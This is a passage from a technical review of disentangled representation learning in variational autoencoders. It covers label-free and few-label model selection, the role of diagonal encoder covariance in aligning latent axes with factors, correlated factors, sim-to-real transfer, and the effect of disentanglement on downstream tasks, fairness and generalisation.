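Estermann and Wattenhofer (2023), in *DAVA*, tested UDR on 60 FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE models for each of three data sets. On rendered images from MPI3D, UDR's correlation with the supervised scores changed sign. They had only five seeds per strength, which is close to the minimum for UDR, but a user with limited computing time would be in the same position. They also tested ModelCentrality, a related method from *InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality* (2019) that picks the model closest to all the others, with closeness measured by the FactorVAE score. ModelCentrality did poorly on a version of dSprites with coloured shapes and backgrounds.

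### Judging one model at a time

Estermann and Wattenhofer propose PIPE, a measure that can evaluate a single model on its own, unlike methods based on agreement. It shuffles each latent dimension across images, as FactorVAE does, and decodes both the real and the shuffled codes. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the two sets of decoded images. The score is $2(1-\text{accuracy})$, using the classifier's accuracy on new examples, so it is 1 if the classifier can only guess. If shuffling produces images unlike any reconstruction, the dimensions are probably dependent.

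PIPE correlated positively with MIG, DCI Disentanglement and the FactorVAE score on all three data sets. Estermann and Wattenhofer describe it as a necessary but not sufficient condition for disentanglement. The rotated Gaussian code would get a perfect score, because shuffling leaves its distribution unchanged. A collapsed model would too. Some FactorVAE models decoded every code to the same image and averaged 0.99, so the researchers had to exclude them.

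The training method DAVA uses the same idea to avoid having to choose a regularisation strength. It raises the capacity target as long as the classifier cannot separate the two sets of images. When the classifier improves, DAVA holds the capacity steady and strengthens the penalty. With the same settings for every data set, it reached an average MIG of 0.62 on 3D Shapes, compared with 0.52 for AnnealedVAE and 0.26 for beta-TCVAE at average strengths. Users still have to choose a seed, and on the MPI3D renderings DAVA's MIG was 0.12 with a spread of 0.09 over five seeds.

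Other label-free measures depend on the type of model or data. *Learning Disentangled Discrete Representations* (2023) replaces the Gaussian code with a discrete one and selects models by how close to discrete the code has become. On average, the selected models had a MIG 22% above the median. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with $\beta$-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) changes one dimension, measures how much of the image moves, and treats less movement as better. This could penalise a dimension that correctly encodes viewing angle, since turning the camera moves most of the picture.

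### Using a hundred labels

Choosing a model is much easier with a small number of labels. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained more than 52,000 models on dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB and 3D Shapes, assuming that someone had labelled 100 or 1,000 images. A hundred images make up 0.01% of dSprites and 0.5% of Cars3D.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained the models without labels and used labels only to choose among them. Each choice was between 36 models, one for each combination of six regularisation strengths and six seeds. Although scores from only 100 images are noisy, MIG and DCI Disentanglement computed from that many ranked the models much as most of the scores from 10,000 images did. SAP was less reliable with 100 labels because it trains a classifier for each factor, and Cars3D contains more than 100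 different cars.

Rough labels also worked. Reducing each factor to at most five values or making 10% of the labels random did not noticeably weaken the ranking, but labelling only two factors did. The researchers therefore recommend labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors precisely.

The second experiment used 90% of the labels for training and the rest for choosing a model. It assigned each factor to one dimension of the mean code and added this loss for labelled images:

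$$-\sum_i\Big[v_i\log s(\mu_i)+(1-v_i)\log\big(1-s(\mu_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $v_i$ is the factor's value scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $s$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into that range. A rotated code cannot make every dimension follow its own factor, so this loss breaks the tie that the unsupervised objectives leave.

The table shows how often, for a randomly chosen data set and score, the best model came from training with 100 labels rather than using them only to select a model. Both approaches covered the same four objectives, so 50% means no difference.

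| Type of label | Training with labels was better |
|---|---|
| Exact | 70.5% |
| At most five values per factor | 64.8% |
| 10% random | 67.5% |
| Only two factors labelled | 50.0% |

With 1,000 labels, training on them was better in 62.6% of trials, even when only two factors had labels. On SmallNORB, an encoder trained only on the labelled images did worse than the models that also used unlabelled images.

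A method that needs labels is no longer unsupervised, as Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues accept. They point out that researchers who pick a model by looking at its traversals are also supervising it, and argue that this supervision should be explicit. The impossibility theorem does not apply, because the labels reveal some of the true factor values. The approach requires people who can recognise the factors, which is realistic for images of toys and cars but may not be for other kinds of measurements.

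### Selection in recent work

Researchers still have no label-free method that reliably identifies good runs. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) calls model selection "a significant open problem" and avoids it by using the true factors for tuning, with MIG as the metric for beta-VAE and FactorVAE. Tuning this way shows what each method can achieve with well-chosen settings, but a user without labels should expect worse results.

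Others still use agreement between seeds to choose settings. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) selects its hyperparameters with a version of UDR. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) uses UDR to set the learning rate and sparsity of a model that looks for concepts inside language models. With five seeds per setting, UDR was usually correlated with how well the model actually recovered the concepts.

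Agreement between models can also be used to select single features instead of whole models. Galperin and Köthe matched the features of one network trained on CelebA with those of five others that differed only in seed. Of the 100 most stable features, 55 had a good match in all five networks and 89 in at least four. A user could keep the well-matched features and discard the rest without deciding which of the six networks was best.

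## Why these models line up with the factors at all

All six objectives give the aligned and rotated Gaussian codes the same value when every dimension has equal noise, and the impossibility theorem shows that images alone cannot determine which code matches the factors. Yet the best runs in the Locatello study separated several factors cleanly, so something in the models or the data must favour the axes that match the factors. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, trace the effect to the encoder's product form, which gives each latent dimension its own independent noise (a diagonal covariance). The "accident" is that VAEs use this form for convenience, not to find factors.

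### How independent noise selects the axes

If the encoder could correlate its noise freely, rotating the code and its noise together would leave the ELBO unchanged. A diagonal encoder, as in Burgess and colleagues' argument, can vary its noise only along the axes, so a rotated code usually needs different noise, which lowers the ELBO.

Take a linear decoder $Mz$ with squared error as its reconstruction loss. Column $c_j$ of the matrix $M$ is the change in the image when $z_j$ rises by one. The reconstruction loss has two parts: the error when decoding the mean code, and the extra error from the noise $\epsilon$. Rotating the code and adjusting the decoder to match leaves the first part alone. The second part is

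$$\mathbb E\|M\epsilon\|^2=\sum_j\|c_j\|^2\sigma_j^2.$$

Now hold the KL term fixed. For dimensions with little noise, the KL term depends on the noise almost entirely through $-\tfrac12\sum_j\log\sigma_j^2$, so the product of the variances is fixed. An arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean, which gives

$$\sum_{j=1}^d\|c_j\|^2\sigma_j^2\ \ge\ d\,\Big(\prod_j\|c_j\|^2\sigma_j^2\Big)^{1/d}.$$

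The two sides are equal when every dimension contributes the same error, so a dimension with a strong effect on the image should have little noise. With the noise divided this way, the best rotation has the smallest product of column lengths.

The decoder's columns are like the edges of a slanted box. Rotating the code changes the edges but not the box's volume. The product of the edge lengths equals that volume when the edges are perpendicular and is larger otherwise, so the noise does the least damage when the columns are orthogonal.

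This resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data by orthogonal directions ordered by variance. If the mean codes are uncorrelated and have unit variance, orthogonal columns point exactly along the principal directions. In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) noted that orthogonality alone had not established the full match with PCA, and proved the match for a simplified linear VAE.

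The earlier example with invented weights shows the size of the effect. Not knowing the position cost 100 nats of reconstruction loss, and not knowing the size cost 10. With $\beta=1$ and the best noise for each code, the losses are:

| Code | Noise variances | KL term | Reconstruction loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor per dimension | 0.005 and 0.05 | 4.15 | 1.00 | 5.15 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 0.009 and 0.009 | 4.70 | 1.00 | 5.70 |

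The rotated code's loss is 0.55 nats higher than the aligned code's at $\beta=1$ and 2.21 nats higher at $\beta=4$. In this linear model, the extra loss is $\beta$ times the measure of non-orthogonality that Gresele and colleagues use, so a larger $\beta$ increases the aligned code's advantage as long as both dimensions stay in use.

A neural decoder is nearly linear over a small enough region, so Rolínek and colleagues apply the argument around each image, using the decoder's Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives introduced earlier. They prove that every local minimum of a simplified training problem is global and gives $J$ orthogonal columns at every image. The simplification assumes that each dimension is either active, with very little noise, or passive. In their experiments on five data sets, the corresponding approximation to the KL term stayed within 3% of the true value for at least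 90% of training.

### When two factors matter equally

If position and size had equal weights, rotating the code would not increase the loss. Rolínek and colleagues tested this case with points from a rectangle placed in three dimensions, using a linear encoder and decoder. They varied the ratio of the rectangle's sides and scored the codes with a variant of MIG. The last column gives the extra loss from a 45-degree rotation, calculated with the formula above.

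| Ratio of sides | Disentanglement score | Extra loss from rotation, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.51 ± 0.28 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.76 ± 0.25 | 0.017 × beta |
| 1.5 | 0.98 ± 0.06 | 0.080 × beta |

When the sides were equal, different restarts gave codes at arbitrary angles. Making the sides modestly unequal aligned the codes in nearly every run, although the difference in loss was small.

Horizontal and vertical position in dSprites affect the image about equally, so this argument seems to leave them tied. A nonlinear code can break the tie, because the prior favours normally distributed codes. Suppose the code converts the coordinates of the dot from the impossibility example to the normal scale. A small step in the code then moves the dot less near an edge than near the middle. At position (0.9, 0.5), a step in the horizontal dimension moves the dot only 44% as far as the same step in the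 vertical one. Rotating the code by 45 degrees would worsen the objective by about 0.30 nats there at $\beta=1$, but would not change it at the centre of the image. This may be why position dimensions usually line up with the horizontal and vertical directions.

### Removing the diagonal covariance

Rolínek and colleagues then gave a beta-VAE an encoder with a full covariance matrix, so its noise could be correlated. They measured disentanglement and the decoder's distance from orthogonality, which is zero when the columns of its Jacobian are perpendicular. For the synthetic data, they used a random neural network to map points from a square into six dimensions.

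| Model | dSprites: score / distance | Synthetic data: score / distance |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE, diagonal covariance | 0.33 / 0.76 | 0.73 / 0.18 |
| Beta-VAE, full covariance | 0.12 / 1.73 | 0.42 / 0.55 |
| Ordinary VAE, diagonal covariance | 0.21 / 1.08 | not reported |
| Autoencoder without noise | 0.09 / 1.62 | 0.59 / 0.54 |
| Random decoder | – / 1.86 | – / 0.89 |

Allowing correlated noise removed most of the beta-VAE's advantage over a plain autoencoder on dSprites. Yang and colleagues found a similar result on three data sets, so there is evidence from more than one experiment that the diagonal form matters. Among restarts of the same beta-VAE, those whose decoders were closer to orthogonal also tended to have higher disentanglement scores.

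These experiments do not show that an unsupervised user would get the same benefit. Rolínek and colleagues chose beta by its disentanglement score and gave the dSprites models exactly five dimensions for five factors. The score of 0.33 had a standard deviation of 0.15 over restarts, so the factors often stayed mixed even with a diagonal covariance.

### Changing the images but not the factors

If the alignment depends on how the images vary locally, a faint change to the images should disrupt it even when the factors stay the same. Zietlow and colleagues tested this on dSprites and 3D Shapes. They trained a beta-VAE several times on each data set and kept the most disentangled and most entangled runs. They then trained another network to add a faint pattern to each image that depended on the image's factor values. The pattern made the images easier to reconstruct from the entangled code and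 harder to reconstruct from the disentangled one. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the pattern could change each pixel by at most 0.1 on dSprites and 0.175 on 3D Shapes.

New models were trained on the altered images and, as a control, on images with random noise of the same maximum size as the alterations. The table gives the mean MIG over ten seeds.

| Method | 3D Shapes: original / altered / noise | dSprites: original / altered / noise |
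|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE | 0.60 / 0.09 / 0.66 | 0.23 / 0.07 / 0.14 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 / 0.07 / 0.33 | 0.27 / 0.20 / 0.16 |
| Beta-TCVAE | 0.58 / 0.24 / 0.60 | 0.25 / 0.14 / 0.20 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 / 0.13 / 0.60 | 0.39 / 0.27 / 0.37 |
| PCL | 0.44 / 0.47 / 0.40 | 0.21 / 0.24 / 0.24 |

The 3D Shapes results strongly support the explanation. Every VAE-based method performed much worse on the altered images, while random noise did not hurt performance. The methods that got worse included FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE, so penalising total correlation did not make up for losing the benefit of the original data.

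On dSprites the evidence is weaker. Random noise also lowered the scores there, and it lowered FactorVAE's score more than the designed pattern did. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that the noise hid factors that change few pixels, such as orientation.

The last two rows show methods that also use the order of images in time. SlowVAE is a VAE whose prior expects most factors to change little between successive images, and its score fell along with the others. Permutation contrastive learning (PCL), which is not a VAE, was unaffected, so the alteration had not destroyed the information needed to find the factors.

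Zietlow and colleagues used regularisation strengths from the literature or better-tuned values, and set the number of dimensions to the number of factors. They also tried a range of strengths on 3D Shapes. Much stronger regularisation recovered some of the lost MIG, but only once models had begun to switch off dimensions needed to represent all the factors, and the researchers excluded those runs. The experiment shows that a deliberately chosen pattern can make the methods fail. Zietlow and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether real data have the helpful structure of the original benchmarks.

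### Distances between images

Michlo and colleagues showed that VAE-based methods can fail when images with similar factor values are not close as measured by the reconstruction loss. A pixel-by-pixel loss reflects how far an object has moved only while its old and new positions overlap. For example, moving a white square ten pixels wide to the right by one pixel on a black background changes 20 pixels, and moving it by five changes 100. Any move of ten pixels or more changes 200, so the loss no longer indicates how far the square has moved.

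*Disentanglement using Vaes resembles distance learning and requires overlapping data* (Michlo, 2022) concludes that the interaction between the data and the reconstruction loss contributes most to disentanglement, although researchers often credit the regularisation. The full-covariance experiment limits this claim, because that model had the same images and the same kind of reconstruction loss but lost most of its alignment with the factors. Distances between images can give the code a sensible layout, but independent noise is needed to fix the direction of its axes.

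### Later theories and their disagreements

Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, studied which rotations keep a factorised encoder's dimensions independent. With a standard normal prior, every rotation does so only if the encoder is Gaussian with the same variance in every dimension. If all the variances differ, the only changes allowed are reordering dimensions and reversing their signs. This result does not depend on the decoder being linear.

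They checked it with 4,000 two-dimensional points whose factors had effects of different sizes. With a diagonal covariance, the angle between the learned and true factors settled on a single solution as the ELBO improved. They also derived an approximation that links the encoder's covariance $\Sigma$ to the decoder. For a Gaussian decoder with unit variance and negligible curvature, it is

$$\Sigma^{-1}\approx I+\frac1\beta J^\top J.$$

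A diagonal $\Sigma$ can therefore match the best covariance only if $J^\top J$ is also diagonal, meaning the columns of $J$ are orthogonal. On MNIST, Kumar and Poole found that allowing noise to be correlated within blocks of dimensions gave $J^\top J$ a similar block structure, as the formula predicts.

They accept that their result does not explain the large differences between seeds in the Locatello study. They suggest that training may often stop short of the best solution. Rolínek and colleagues' simplified problem has no suboptimal local minima, so it cannot explain those differences either.

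Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, study the limit in which the decoder's noise becomes very small. With the best possible encoder, they find

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x)\approx\log p(x)-c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is Gresele and colleagues' measure of non-orthogonality at the code for $x$. For the rotated position and size code above, it is 0.55 nats. Ordinary maximum likelihood lacks this term, so on this account the gap between the ELBO and the likelihood is useful because it favours orthogonal columns.

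The derivation assumes that codes have as many dimensions as images, which is far from true in practice. Reizinger and colleagues nevertheless tested an ordinary VAE on images of simple shapes with four factors. In the best model, the correlations between learned and true factors were 0.989 for vertical position, 0.996 for horizontal position, 0.933 for size and 0.989 for colour. They left out shape and rotation, which are known to cause difficulties, and suspect the test succeeded because the data nearly satisfied the orthogonality condition. In a separate test with three synthetic factors and 100 seeds, recovery got worse when they added a mixing step that broke the condition.

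Bhowal, Soni and Rambhatla (2024), in *Why do Variational Autoencoders Really Promote Disentanglement?*, argue that a local linear approximation is too crude for real decoders. They describe the decoder near each image as a matrix followed by a nonlinear function, and prove that training favours orthogonal columns in the matrix. Rolínek and colleagues' result concerns the columns of the whole decoder's Jacobian, which need not be orthogonal in this account.

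Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, replies that the split between matrix and nonlinear function is not well defined. For example, one could multiply the matrix by another invertible matrix and let the nonlinear function undo the change. The decoder would stay the same, but the matrix's columns might no longer be orthogonal.

Allen also replaces Kumar and Poole's approximation with an exact identity. If $s^2$ is the decoder's noise variance, $g(z)$ its output and $H_z$ its second derivatives, the best Gaussian covariance satisfies

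$$\Sigma^{-1}=I+\frac{1}{\beta s^2}\,\mathbb E_{q(z|x)}\big[J^\top J-(x-g(z))^\top H_z\big].$$

A diagonal encoder can match this only if the average on the right is diagonal. The columns need not be orthogonal at every point, because the two terms can cancel each other, and errors at different points can also cancel. Allen suggests that this looseness may explain why disentanglement is inconsistent in practice. A larger beta widens the encoder's distributions, so the pressure towards orthogonality acts over a larger part of the code.

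For Allen, disentanglement requires orthogonal columns, and the length of each column must depend only on its own dimension. Changing one factor must therefore not alter how strongly another affects the image. This is stricter than requiring one dimension per factor, and even the true factors of dSprites do not meet it, because the effect of position depends on size. Moving a square with ten-pixel sides by one pixel changes 20 pixels, but the same move changes 40 if the sides are 20 pixels long.

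Allen also disputes the proof in *Embrace the Gap*, listing several errors, including an invalid inequality between squared distances. But the linear calculation above gives the same penalty without that proof, and the results of Reizinger and colleagues' numerical test with a fixed nonlinear decoder also approached their formula. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether *Embrace the Gap* proves the general nonlinear result.

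Allen's experiments agree with the earlier ones on the role of independent noise. On dSprites, disentanglement averaged over five runs broadly increased with beta for diagonal encoders but showed no clear trend for full ones. On CelebA, the diagonal models' latent traversals separated properties such as lighting and face direction more clearly, while both kinds of model reconstructed images about equally well.

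### Building a preference for axes into the model

If the alignment is partly an unintended effect of the encoder, a model could instead favour particular axes by design, for example through a different prior. Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, call the beta-VAE objective invariant to rotation under a standard normal prior, though Kumar and Poole point out that this requires a flexible encoder. Mathieu and colleagues report that simple changes to the prior can improve disentanglement with little or no loss of reconstruction quality.

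Another way is to restrict the values a dimension can take. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu et al., 2023) gives each dimension a short list of learned values and strongly penalises large network weights. In the earlier example with a square in one of four corners, the separated code needs two values per dimension but the version rotated by 45 degrees needs three, so a limit of two would rule out that rotation. This limit would still allow a code whose second dimension records which diagonal the square is on, so the method also relies on a preference for simple decoders. *Tripod* (2024) combines quantisation with two penalties, one on dependence between dimensions and one on dimensions changing each other's effect on the image.

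*Integrating Latent Block Models into Variational Autoencoders for Disentangled Representation Learning* (Essalih, Khoufache and colleagues, 2026) presents LBM-VAE, which learns a structured prior. The model sorts the images into clusters and the latent dimensions into groups, and gives each cluster-group pair its own Gaussian distribution, so a factor can occupy several dimensions. The table shows means and standard deviations over ten seeds on 3D Shapes. HFS is an extra penalty that encourages every combination of latent values to occur.

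| Method | MIG | DCI Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE | 0.268 ± 0.079 | 0.603 ± 0.129 |
| Beta-TCVAE | 0.312 ± 0.171 | 0.741 ± 0.085 |
| Beta-VAE with HFS | 0.616 ± 0.181 | 0.765 ± 0.179 |
| Beta-TCVAE with HFS | 0.534 ± 0.204 | 0.848 ± 0.079 |
| LBM-VAE | 0.452 ± 0.124 | 0.899 ± 0.107 |

LBM-VAE had the highest DCI Disentanglement, but its lead over beta-TCVAE with HFS was only about 1.2 standard errors. Its MIG was lower, partly because it lets a factor occupy several dimensions. The learned groups were also imperfect. One mixed the object's colour and shape with the colour of the floor.

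The comparison controlled for random seeds and used the same encoder and decoder design, but tuning was limited. Essalih and colleagues ran both older objectives only at $\beta=6$ and gave them 10 dimensions, while LBM-VAE had 15. They also set the maximum number of groups to the number of true factors, and the number of image clusters to the number of object shapes. A user with unlabelled images would not know either number.

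## Correlated factors, real images and later tasks

The factors in the benchmark data sets are independent, but factors in other data rarely are. For example, tall people in photographs tend to have long feet. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, tested the same six objectives on images with correlated factors.

### Why independence becomes the wrong target

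Suppose height and foot length, both scaled to variance 1, are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8. A code with one dimension for each factor has the same correlation, so its total correlation is $-\tfrac12\log(1-0.8^2)=0.51$ nats. Another code could hold the sum of the two factors in one dimension and their difference in the other, each rescaled to variance 1. Those dimensions are independent, so their total correlation is zero. If the encoder's noise is small, FactorVAE with $\gamma=40$ adds about 20 nats to the loss of the code that separates the factors, and DIP-VAE with $\lambda_{od}=10$ adds about 13 nats. Neither adds anything to the loss of the mixed code.

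The ordinary VAE objective also favours the mixed code. The prior has independent dimensions, so a decoder with one dimension per factor would generate tall people with tiny feet far too often. If both factors can be determined from each image, that decoder's average log-likelihood is 0.51 nats below the best possible value.

Träuble and colleagues prove a general version, assuming that the prior has independent dimensions, the true factors are dependent, and some smooth, invertible function turns the factors' distribution into the prior. A model can then match the distribution of the images exactly only if its code is entangled. If each dimension followed a single factor, the dependent factors would make the dimensions dependent too, which contradicts the prior. The disentangled code therefore fits the data worse than an entangled one, whereas under the impossibility theorem the two fit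 equally well.

### Training on correlated factors

The proof concerns the best possible likelihood, which a trained network may not reach. To test what happens in practice, Träuble and colleagues made some pairs of factor values much more common than others. If $a$ and $b$ are the two factors, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, the probability of a pair is proportional to $e^{-(a-b)^2/2\sigma^2}$, so the two values tend to be close together. A smaller $\sigma$ means a stronger correlation. They made five such data sets, three from 3D Shapes and one each from dSprites and MPI3D. They then trained 2,880 models without labels, using six regularisation strengths and five seeds for each objective.

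The table gives the average entanglement score for the correlated pair of factors, followed by the median for the other pairs. A higher score means the two factors are harder to separate in the code.

| Correlated pair | $\sigma=0.2$ | $\sigma=0.4$ | $\sigma=0.7$ | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 / 0.09 | 0.26 / 0.09 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.08 / 0.08 |
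| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.16 / 0.13 | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.13 |
| MPI3D: the two arm angles | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.19 / 0.16 | 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.16 / 0.15 |

The effect is large on 3D Shapes and much smaller on the other two datasets. Weak correlations did little harm on any of the three. With strong correlations, models typically used one dimension for the direction in which both factors increase together and another for the perpendicular direction, like the sum and difference in the example. These are the principal directions that the PCA account would predict.

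A score averaged over all factors can hide this fault. On 3D Shapes at $\sigma=0.2$, the model with the highest DCI score out of 180 still mixed size with viewing angle, although it separated the other factors well. It could nevertheless reconstruct large objects at small viewing angles, a combination with practically zero probability in training.

### Repairing the mixed dimensions

A few labels can correct a model after training. Träuble and colleagues used them to find the two mixed dimensions, fitted a linear regression that predicts the two factors from those dimensions, and replaced the dimensions with the predictions. With 100 labelled images, the entanglement score for size and viewing angle fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at $\sigma=0.2$, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at $\sigma=0.4$. Using 10,000 labels gave little further improvement. This linear correction can fail when the mixture involves other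 dimensions or when a factor has no natural order, as with colour categories.

The other remedy uses pairs of images instead of labels. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) presents Ada-GVAE, a VAE trained on pairs of images that share most of their factors. It estimates which dimensions of the code are unchanged within each pair and gives both images the same averaged distribution in those dimensions. If the images differ only in object size, a code with a separate dimension for size can share all the others. If the code instead mixes size with another factor across two dimensions, both change, and averaging either one would lose information about size.

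Träuble and colleagues trained 1,380 models on pairs of images that differed in one factor. These models often reached a perfect DCI score, even when the pairs followed the same correlation as the rest of the data. The method requires knowing that two images differ in only a few factors. This may be realistic for neighbouring frames of a video, but such pairs are harder to arrange for attributes such as a person's sex or race.

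### From simulation to photographs

Photographs contain reflections, camera distortions and fine detail that simple renderings lack. Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues (2019), in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, built MPI3D to measure the difference. They photographed a robot arm holding 3D-printed objects in every combination of seven factors, then made a realistic and a simplified simulation of the same scenes. Each version has 1,036,800 images. They trained 270 models, covering all six objectives, each with five strengths and three seeds.

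Encoders trained on either simulation had much lower MIG on the photographs than encoders trained on the photographs. *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) reports a similar drop for beta-TCVAE. The model's FactorVAE score was 0.58 when it was trained and tested on the same kind of image, but 0.36 when it was trained on simulations and tested on photographs.

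The choice of objective and strength transferred better. Gondal and colleagues picked the combination that did best in simulation and compared it with a random one, training both on photographs. The chosen combination did better 72% of the time when picked using the realistic simulation and 78% when picked using the simplified one. In the Locatello study, a similar test across different data sets and scores succeeded only 52.7% of the time. The simulations were probably more useful for choosing because they showed the same objects, factors and camera positions as the photographs. With three seeds per setting, the difference between 72% and 78% may be chance.

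### A larger network for a robot scene

*On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) used a more complex scene in which a robot finger moves a cube. The data set has one million simulated images at 128 by 128 pixels and 1,809 real photographs. The finger can hide parts of the cube. Some combinations of the seven factors never occur because the finger cannot pass through the cube or the floor.

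Dittadi and colleagues first used the network from the Locatello study, but none of their models captured every factor. Cube rotation and the angle of the finger's lowest joint were the hardest, probably because they change few pixels. They then designed a network with 16.3 million parameters, about 20 times as many, and trained 1,080 beta-VAEs with it. Most of these reconstructed the scenes in detail, but only models trained on pairs that differed in one factor became highly disentangled. Of those, 29% had a DCI score above 0.99. The bigger network therefore improved reconstruction but did not remove the need for supervision, at least for beta-VAE with $\beta$ up to 4, the only objective they tested.

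Weak supervision also made it easier to choose a model. Among models trained on pairs, those with a lower reconstruction loss and a higher ELBO tended to have higher DCI and MIG, so a user could choose among them without knowing the factors. The Locatello study found no such consistent relation for unsupervised models.

Dittadi and colleagues then tested whether disentanglement helps when the data change. They trained predictors of factors other than colour on images with some cube colours and tested them on images with different ones. When the encoder had already seen all the colours, higher disentanglement went with lower error. The relation was strong for boosted trees and mild for neural networks. It weakened when the colours were also new to the encoder, and almost disappeared on real photographs. On photographs, adding noise to the encoder's training images helped more than disentanglement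 did. With noise, the average error in the cube's position was below 5% of its range on each axis, even in photographs.

### Learning from few labels

One of the main arguments for disentanglement is that later learning should need fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues tested this on the simplest possible task, predicting each factor's value from the mean code. They trained logistic regressions and boosted trees on different numbers of labelled images and computed

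$$\text{statistical efficiency}=\frac{\text{accuracy with 100 labels}}{\text{accuracy with 10,000 labels}}.$$

Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably go with higher efficiency. Most scores correlated with accuracy on the dSprites variants and to some degree on 3D Shapes, but weakly or not at all on other datasets, such as Cars3D. Even where the correlation exists, it may only be because higher-scoring codes contain more information about the factors.

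The efficiency ratio can rank a poor code above a better one. A code that gives 50% accuracy with both 100 and 10,000 labels has an efficiency of 1, while one that gives 80% with 100 labels and 100% with 10,000 has an efficiency of 0.8. Some AnnealedVAE models looked efficient on Scream-dSprites for this reason.

The main exception was 3D Shapes, where, with boosted trees, models with higher DCI Disentanglement or MIG were more efficient and also more accurate with 100 labels. The type of predictor probably matters. Logistic regression uses weighted sums of the dimensions, so it can easily undo a rotation of the code, whereas a tree splits on one dimension at a time and needs many splits to follow a diagonal boundary. This difference could also explain why disentanglement helped trees more than neural networks in the robot experiment.

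Locatello and colleagues urge caution about their negative result. Few of their models were well disentangled, so models trained with labels might produce a different result. They also point out that predicting factors one by one makes little use of how a code is organised, and that other tasks might benefit more from that organisation.

### Reasoning puzzles

Comparing images is a task of that kind. Van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, made puzzles like Raven's matrices, which often appear in IQ tests. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of images with the last one missing, and the solver must choose it from six candidates. In each row, one to three factors, such as object colour, stay constant. If colour has its own dimension, the solver can check whether it stays constant by comparing one number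 per image, but with a rotated code the solver must first learn to extract colour.

"Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?" (van Steenkiste et al., 2019) covers 360 encoders, trained with all six objectives on modified versions of dSprites and 3D Shapes, and 3,600 networks trained to solve puzzles from the encoders' codes. During the puzzle networks' first 20,000 training steps, the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores correlated strongly with puzzle accuracy. DCI Disentanglement correlated somewhat less, and MIG and SAP only weakly. By 100,000 steps, the advantage of disentangled codes had largely gone, and reconstruction error had become a better predictor of accuracy.

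Disentanglement therefore made learning faster but barely improved the final result. Even the "few-sample" period covered 640,000 puzzles, from 20,000 steps with 32 new puzzles each. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* repeated the test on 3D Shapes with weakly supervised models and also found a benefit only when the solver had seen relatively few puzzles.

### Fairness

Separate dimensions could also stop a prediction from depending on something irrelevant. Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, took the 12,600 models of the 2019 comparison and trained more than 90,000 boosted-tree predictors on their codes. Each predicted one factor, while another factor served as the sensitive attribute, like a person's sex in a hiring decision. The predictor never received the sensitive factor as a label. Their unfairness measure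 is

$$\frac1{|S|}\sum_{s}\mathrm{TV}\big(p(\hat y),\,p(\hat y\,|\,s)\big),$$

where $\hat y$ is the prediction, $S$ is the set of sensitive values, and TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. It is zero when the sensitive factor has no effect on how often each prediction occurs.

Predictions can be unfair even if the target and the sensitive factor are independent. Suppose both are 0 or 1 with equal probability and the image reveals only their sum. When the sum is 1, the best predictor can only guess at random. Overall, it predicts 1 in 75% of cases where the sensitive factor is 1 but in 25% of cases where it is 0, so the unfairness is 0.25. No code could fix this, because the image doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two factors apart. A disentangled code can help when the image contains that information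 but the predictor fails to separate the factors.

In the experiment, unfairness reached 15% to 25% on five of the seven data sets. Higher scores on every disentanglement metric except Modularity were consistently associated with lower unfairness, most strongly for DCI Disentanglement. More accurate predictions were also fairer, so part of the association may reflect how much the code reveals about the target rather than how well it separates the factors. All the factors in this experiment were independent. Träuble and colleagues found that unfairness rose substantially when the target and the sensitive factor were correlated, and that training on pairs of images greatly reduced the unfairness.

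### New combinations of familiar factors

In the few-label, puzzle and fairness tests, the encoder had trained on the same distribution of images that it was later tested on. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, removed combinations of factors from the training images and tested whether the models could reconstruct images with those combinations. A person who knows what a square is and where the right side of a picture is can imagine a square there without having seen one. If a disentangled code captured this ability, it should help a model reconstruct the missing combinations.

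They compared ordinary VAEs, beta-VAEs and FactorVAEs under three conditions. The dSprites versions were:

| What the training images leave out | Result |
|---|---|
| One narrow combination of all five factors, such as small ellipses at certain angles in one corner | All models succeeded |
| Every square in the right half, at any size, angle or height | All models failed |
| Every shape in the right half | All models failed |

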